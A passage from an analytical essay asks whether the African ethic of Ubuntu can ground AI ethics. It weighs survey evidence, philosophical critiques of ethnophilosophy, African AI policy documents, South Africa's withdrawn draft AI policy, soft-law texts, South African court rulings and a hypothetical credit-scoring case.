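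The survey also invited people to describe trust in their own words. Their answers combined terms common in AI policy, such as reliability and transparency, with honesty, goodwill and loyalty. One respondent called trust "a two-way relation". Amugongo and colleagues think many of these answers fit an African relational account by the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, in which a person can trust someone's good intentions without being certain of their competence.

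This is weak evidence of a distinct African outlook. Nobody from outside Africa answered the same questions, and people in Norway or Peru might also say that no one succeeds alone and that trust depends on goodwill. Amugongo and colleagues acknowledge that linking trust to morality is not unique to Africans. Where people lived also seemed to matter. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 said they would trust AI used by their local doctor and in a national hospital, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. Both groups had grown up in Africa, so an African upbringing alone cannot explain the gap.

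The answers from Namibia and South Africa complicate the contrast between a communal southern Africa and an individualist West. Many respondents there must have agreed with both statements, which suggests that they value community but also want to be free of its judgement. Amugongo and colleagues warn that their sample cannot represent the continent and call for studies in people's home languages.

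### One philosophy for a continent

Even a much better survey would not settle whether it makes sense to speak of one African ethic. Paulin Hountondji, a philosopher from Benin, raised this problem in the 1970s when he attacked ethnophilosophy, the practice of drawing a single philosophy from a people's proverbs and customs and attributing it to the whole group. He objected that philosophy consists of arguments that individuals make and others dispute, and that the unanimity of African societies was a myth. One of his targets was the Rwandan priest Alexis Kagame, who, as far as Gade could find, was also the first African to publish a text containing the word "ubuntu".

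The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Ubuntu as ethnophilosophy, though not as a criticism. Its entry says that Africans have "a unified form of knowledge" despite differences of place, history and ethnicity. Robinson-Morris, in *Ubuntu*, repeats the claim that this ancient philosophy stretches from Senegal to Zanzibar. Kujenga Amani's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics for Peacebuilding through African Epistemologies* (2024) describes African ways of knowing in general as rooted in interconnectedness, human dignity and communal well-being.

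Some scholars support such claims by listing words related to "ubuntu" in other languages, such as *umundu* in Kikuyu, spoken in Kenya, and *gimuntu* in Kikongo, spoken in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Gade replies that nobody has properly investigated what speakers mean by these words, and that South Africans do not agree on what "ubuntu" means either. The listed words also all come from Bantu languages, so they are not evidence about speakers of Akan, Yoruba, Amharic or Arabic.

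Metz defines African ethics more cautiously, as moral beliefs found among many indigenous black peoples, as opposed to peoples of Arab descent in the north. Yilma objects that this leaves out about a dozen member states of the African Union. In a 2022 book, Metz held that how African a theory is depends on how far it draws on ideas that have been prominent in sub-Saharan thought and practice. This is a good answer to the charge of essentialism. Cricket is an English game even though many English people dislike it and many Indians love it, and an idea can be African in the same loose way. But the answer still leaves out North Africa, because Metz measures how African a theory is by sub-Saharan ideas.

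Some advocates of Ubuntu for AI acknowledge limits to how widely it is held in Africa. Yilma notes that Gwagwa and colleagues acknowledge that it is mainly a southern African concept, and that Mhlambi, who had called it "pan-African" in 2019, does too. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who has drawn on Ubuntu in writing about robots, grants that Ubuntu has probably faded as a major value system in most of the continent.

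### Other African starting points

One remedy is to draw on more traditions. *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) derives six principles from an analysis of 50 documents. It uses Yoruba, Akan, Igbo, Ethiopian and Swahili ideas as well as Ubuntu, so it does not treat one region's values as representative of the rest. But it too defines Africa as sub-Saharan Africa, and its 50 documents record the views of people who write about data and ethics, which other Africans may not share. The researchers acknowledge that they are based in the United States, which matters because they decided what the documents had in common.

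Other scholars start from a single people. Inusah (2025), in *Rethinking AI ethics through an Akan ontology*, proposes an "ethics of becoming" for sustainable AI, based on the thought of the Akan, who live mainly in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. *AI4people* takes the perspective of the Ga, also from Ghana. These proposals avoid treating Africa as one culture, but they can still assume that everyone within a people thinks alike. The Akan philosophers Kwasi Wiredu and Kwame Gyekye disagreed about what the Akan concept of a person is. In another project, according to STIAS's *Husein Inusah*, Inusah works from Akan and Yoruba proverbs, material of a kind that Hountondji thought could not amount to a philosophy by itself. Inusah can answer Hountondji by offering a personal theory that uses Akan ideas and defending it with arguments, as Metz does with Ubuntu.

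### Does it matter whether Africans hold it?

This answer creates a dilemma for advocates who want Ubuntu both to represent Africans and to improve everyone's ethics. If they defend it by argument alone, the history, the interviews and the survey don't undermine it, but advocates can no longer claim that it represents Africans. To keep that claim, they need evidence, which so far is thin even for southern Africa.

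Advocates can avoid part of the dilemma by separating representation from fair treatment. To correct epistemic injustice, the drafters of AI principles need to judge Ubuntu on its merits, as they would a European theory. Ubuntu therefore deserves consideration even if only a minority of Africans accept it.

But Akan and Ga ideas deserve consideration for the same reason, and so do the views of Africans who put individual freedom first. A Ghanaian government that wanted its AI rules to reflect its citizens' values would have to ask Ghanaians what they think rather than choose Ubuntu just because it is African.

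## Readings of AI papers, policies and law: can Ubuntu be applied and enforced?

Even if a country's citizens wanted AI to follow Ubuntu, engineers and judges would still have to work out what Ubuntu requires of a particular system. Critics have looked for guidance in academic papers and official documents and found little.

### Too general to build with?

Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, argues that Ubuntu is not action-guiding, meaning that it isn't specific enough to determine which of several options someone should choose. He accepts that engineers can build values into technology through a method called value-sensitive design, but the method only works if the value has clear content. A developer can't infer from the saying "a person is a person through other persons" what to change in a product. Lists of Ubuntu's values don't help much either. Gwagwa and colleagues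 name solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but Yilma replies that a word like "solidarity" itself has many meanings.

Much of this is also true of fairness, which appears in almost every set of AI principles. But lawyers have spent decades writing and interpreting discrimination statutes, and engineers can use software such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 to measure how a model's errors differ between groups. The software cannot settle which measure of fairness matters most when two conflict, but nobody has yet done even comparable work for Ubuntu. Yilma does not think such work impossible, and ends by calling for studies that turn African ethics into specific norms. His examples of vagueness also come from the saying and the lists of values, and Metz's principle of friendship is more exact than either.

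The University of Cape Town essay on Ubuntu as a buzzword makes a similar complaint about how scholars write. A typical paper describes a problem such as bias or data colonialism, then introduces Ubuntu as a contrast to Western individualism. It praises care and harmony but does not show that Ubuntu leads to a different analysis or institution. In the abstract for the seminar *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, Nyamnjoh adds that these debates often reduce Africa's whole contribution to an invocation of Ubuntu.

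The essay also describes some exceptions, and the clearest concern privacy and consent. Because one person's data affects others, writers who start from relationships want collective oversight as well as individual consent. Such oversight would change how an institution works, though the essay notes that relational frameworks other than Ubuntu also support it. A second exception is Mensah and van Wynsberghe's work on the environment. They treat the dumping of electronic waste in Africa as a breach of duties between peoples and generations, where a regulator might see only a failure to comply with rules. The essay describes their argument as forceful but short on procedure.

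A dispute over heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA that children inherit, shows what can happen when writers use Ubuntu loosely. Shozi and Thaldar appealed to Ubuntu in arguing that future generations should have equal access to the technology. The University of Cape Town's *Ethics Washing* accuses them of using Ubuntu to dress up liberal conclusions they had already reached. Phila Msimang, by contrast, drew on the Ubuntu ideal of becoming a good ancestor to argue for caution about risks to descendants. The clash does not prove that Ubuntu is empty, since followers of Kant also disagree with one another. But a regulator could not resolve it just by requiring policy to follow Ubuntu, because both sides already claim to do so.

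### An attempt at design principles

*Beyond Abstract Compliance*, by Lameck Amugongo, Tutaleni Asino and Nicola Bidwell, gives the most detailed answer to the charge that Ubuntu is vague. It proposes four principles for building trust into AI. Communitarianism requires developers to involve communities in decisions and to serve the common good. Respect for others means protecting everyone's dignity, whatever their ability to reason. Integrity means being honest and taking responsibility for harm. Design publicity, an idea taken from earlier work on transparency, means explaining from the start what a system is for and why its makers designed it as they did.

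They apply the principles to each stage of development, using the example of software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would first meet the developers to agree on the system's goals. They would help choose the data, and patients could control the reuse of their records without penalty. The same groups would define success, perhaps as fewer inappropriate prescriptions with no added delay in treatment. After launch, doctors could see the system's failure rates on a dashboard. If the system caused harm, the team would have to admit the failure, investigate it and repair the damage.

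This is much more useful to an engineer than a proverb, but most of the steps are already familiar from participatory design, in which developers involve users throughout a project. The three researchers concede that their principles may overlap with existing ones. Two of their recommendations draw more on Ubuntu. They want communities to give collective consent and vet AI systems, and they say an AI tutor must not replace teachers, because education is a relationship and not just a transfer of knowledge. But they do not say whose decision should prevail when a community consents and a member objects.

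The proposal is also untested. Its two cases, in healthcare and education, are illustrations, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no metrics for evaluating trust. An auditor could check whether a developer held the workshops, but not whether the workshops built the intended relationship.

### What African AI policies contain

If Ubuntu were already shaping AI governance in Africa, it should appear in government documents. Yilma read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, published between 2018 and 2023, along with several continental texts. He chose these five because they were the only African countries that had published strategies in English.

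He found almost no trace of Ubuntu in the national strategies. The drafters in Mauritius used Western policies as their benchmark and called for a code of ethics without saying what it should contain. Egypt's strategy had no ethical framework, and a later charter filled the gap with five principles that are standard in Western guidelines. Ghana's strategy included plans to circulate guidance from UNESCO and from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Rwanda's policy promised practical ethical guidelines but did not mention Ubuntu, although other scholars describe the ethic as prominent there.

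Yilma makes a partial exception for Benin. Its strategy does not name Ubuntu, but says that developers should consider "people, the planet, prosperity, peace", solidarity and several other concepts, some of which he associates with Ubuntu. But Benin's drafters may not have had Ubuntu in mind, and international documents are a simpler explanation for the wording. People, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five headings of the United Nations' 2030 development agenda, and solidarity is among the principles that Jobin and colleagues found in AI guidelines from around the world.

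The lack of any mention of Ubuntu in the other four strategies is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of these countries is on the southern African mainland, where Ubuntu is best established, and few people would expect to find it in Egypt. Yilma also points out that government ministries led most of the drafting, and that teams without ethicists may neglect ethics of any kind. His better evidence is a 2021 blueprint for African AI strategies from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. South Africa led the work, yet the blueprint contains nothing from Ubuntu.

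The African Union's 2024 continental strategy does mention Ubuntu. In a passage that Yilma quotes, the drafters wanted future AI guidelines to respect "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality". This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that, apart from Benin's strategy, none of the national or continental initiatives refers to Ubuntu or implies it. His more careful claim, that they rarely do so, is correct. He argues that "respect" may only require the guidelines not to damage Ubuntu, rather than to build on it. The description of Ubuntu is a bigger problem. Metz and the moderate communitarians deny that the community simply comes before the individual, so a drafter who followed this wording literally would adopt a version of Ubuntu that they reject.

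South Africa came closer to a national policy based on Ubuntu. Its Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) described Ubuntu as "a beacon and a lens" that would guide AI policy towards human dignity, fairness and social equity. But this passage is in a chapter on culture and international co-operation. The chapter on ethics separately lists six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Microsoft publishes the same six, in the same order, as its principles for responsible AI.

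Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, announced the withdrawal of the draft policy on 26 April after officials confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies issued the formal notice, *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), in June. A new draft was due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to Van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. In November, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. Members of parliament were also considering a dedicated AI Act.

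In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) mainly argues that the African Union's strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria copy foreign models of governance with little adaptation to local ideas and legal traditions. He proposes governance that draws on Ubuntu and other African traditions, with community accountability and regional co-ordination. *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* also suggests that African efforts may amount to mimicry.

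South Africa's six principles and Egypt's charter fit this account well. The African Union's strategy fits less clearly. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), the strategy shares some language with the European Union's AI Act but classifies risks differently, by the harm they could do to African societies. Borrowing can also be sensible. A country with few specialists may do well to copy a foreign rule on testing medical software, provided the rule works in its own hospitals. Still, Effoduh's argument explains why Ubuntu rarely appears beyond the preamble, since drafters who start from a foreign template have no obvious place to put it.

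### What the international texts require

A legal rule has to specify who must obey it, how to tell whether they have broken it, and what happens if they have. The international texts that draw on Ubuntu specify none of these for Ubuntu itself.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in 2021, has a section on "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026) refers to an "Ubuntu paragraph" in the Recommendation, but the section does not use the word "Ubuntu". Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who helped draft it, has explained that the experts added the passage to bring in Ubuntu along with Buddhism and Taoism. The passage affirms that human beings depend on one another and on nature. Yilma complains that it does not explain how this interdependence applies to AI, and a passage that Buddhists, Taoists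 and followers of Ubuntu can all accept was unlikely to be very specific.

In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the continent's main human rights treaty, adopted Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study*. The Commission noted that AI affects rights to privacy, work, education and health, and resolved to commission a study. The preamble lists Ubuntu among the African values that AI governance should take into account, alongside "communitarian ethos" and freedom from domination and discrimination. Yilma finds the list muddled, because Ubuntu is itself communitarian and freedom from discrimination is not distinctively African.

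Both texts are soft law, meaning official statements of norms that are not legally binding. So is the African Union's strategy, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* describes as guidance that could lead to a binding regional treaty. Soft law can still influence binding law, because governments copy it into statutes and judges sometimes consult it when a statute is unclear. But a government that copied the UNESCO passage into a statute would still have to decide what the passage requires anyone to do.

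The African Commission's study could have supplied the missing detail. The Commission released a draft for comment in April 2025, according to ICNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law. Yilma reports that the draft gives only a few pages to ethics. It mentions Ubuntu as a framework that includes solidarity and respect, and leaves African states and "stakeholders" to work out which values AI systems should embody. He also notes that this wording may leave out foreign AI companies, whose neglect of African values prompted the complaint. ICNL and several African digital-rights groups asked the Commission to put more emphasis on civil society's role in writing national AI strategies.

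### Ubuntu in South African courts

South African judges have used Ubuntu for three decades, which is the best reply to the charge that nobody can enforce it. In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), the case of two men sentenced to death for murder, all eleven judges of the new Constitutional Court found the death penalty unconstitutional. The main judgment, by Arthur Chaskalson, rested on the interim constitution's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading punishment. Several other judges also relied on Ubuntu, which that constitution mentioned. Justice Pius Langa linked it to the interdependence of a community's members and the value of each life, and Justice Yvonne Mokgoro treated it as a shared South African value that should help judges interpret rights.

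Chaskalson was willing to assume that most South Africans wanted to keep the death penalty for the worst murders, but held that public opinion could not decide the case. Judges invoked Ubuntu in a decision that protected two convicted murderers, probably against the wishes of the majority. This is evidence against the view that Ubuntu must sacrifice individuals to the community.

Yilma takes Ubuntu's absence from the final 1996 Constitution as a sign that it is not well entrenched even in South Africa. But the courts have continued to use it. In *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004), the Constitutional Court refused to let a city evict people from shacks on private land. Justice Albie Sachs wrote that the spirit of ubuntu "suffuses the whole constitutional order".

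In both cases, though, other laws provided the parts of a rule that Ubuntu lacks. The bill of rights bound the state and allowed the Court to strike down the death penalty. A statute allowed courts to order an eviction only if it was "just and equitable". Ubuntu helped the judges decide what counted as cruel or equitable. It could do the same for AI if a statute required a company to treat people fairly, but a judge could not fine the company simply for lacking ubuntu.

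Two legal scholars have criticised even this limited use. In 2002, Irma Kroeze argued that judges had loaded so many values onto Ubuntu, from dignity to social justice, that the concept could not carry them all. *Makwanyane* gives this some support, since Chaskalson reached the same result while relying little on Ubuntu. In 2009, Ilze Keevy argued that Ubuntu has definite content, rooted in traditional religion and custom, and that some of it conflicts with the Constitution's commitment to equality, including for women. Judges can answer Keevy by using only the parts of Ubuntu that agree with the bill of rights, but this strengthens Kroeze's objection, because Ubuntu then takes its meaning from the bill of rights.

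### A lender and an applicant's contacts

An invented case can test whether a more exact version of Ubuntu would do better. Suppose parliament requires credit-scoring models to "comply with Ubuntu" but gives no further details. A lender in Johannesburg wants to use the contact list on each applicant's phone and adjust the applicant's score according to how well those contacts have repaid their own loans. Out of 10,000 applicants, the old model approves 6,000. With the contact data, the lender can approve 6,600 at the same default rate. The new model accepts 900 people the old one rejected, mostly for having no credit history, and rejects 300 the old one accepted, because their friends and relatives repay badly.

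The lender can argue that its new model honours communal relationships, as Metz's principle requires, because it helps 900 people whom banks usually ignore and treats applicants as members of a community. Members of a *stokvel*, a South African savings club, already rely on one another's reputations. The lender could also use Metz's defence of bureaucracy to argue that an impersonal score is acceptable if it lets the firm serve more people.

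An opponent can appeal to the same principle. The 300 lose their loans because of what other people did. The contacts never agreed to the use of their records, and the applicant cannot agree for them. The model also gives people a reason to delete a cousin who is in debt, or to stop taking his calls, so it penalises the loyalty that Ubuntu is supposed to value. An adviser who thought only about the applicant's consent could easily miss this last harm, so Ubuntu does improve the analysis here.

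But it does not settle the matter. Metz rejects maximising friendship, so the lender cannot simply subtract the friendliness the 300 lose from what the 900 gain. Metz also rules out very unfriendly means, so the lender may not secretly collect the contact lists or phone an applicant's relatives to shame him into paying. Even if the lender is open about what it does, reasonable judges could disagree about whether assessing people by their friends' debts is very unfriendly or only slightly so, since Metz's principle provides no way to measure this.

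Parliament could write a narrower rule, for example one that lets a lender use a contact's repayment record only if that person has agreed to vouch for the applicant. Anyone refused a loan in breach of the rule could ask an ombudsperson, such as the one in South Africa's withdrawn draft, to order a new score. The lender would know its duty, an auditor could check compliance, and the applicant would have a remedy. The rule also fits Ubuntu well, because vouching for someone is a relationship that both people choose. But Parliament could have reached the same rule through data protection law, since South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act already restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling of a person's creditworthiness. And a parliament that cared most about the 900 could have cited Ubuntu to justify letting the lender use the whole contact list.
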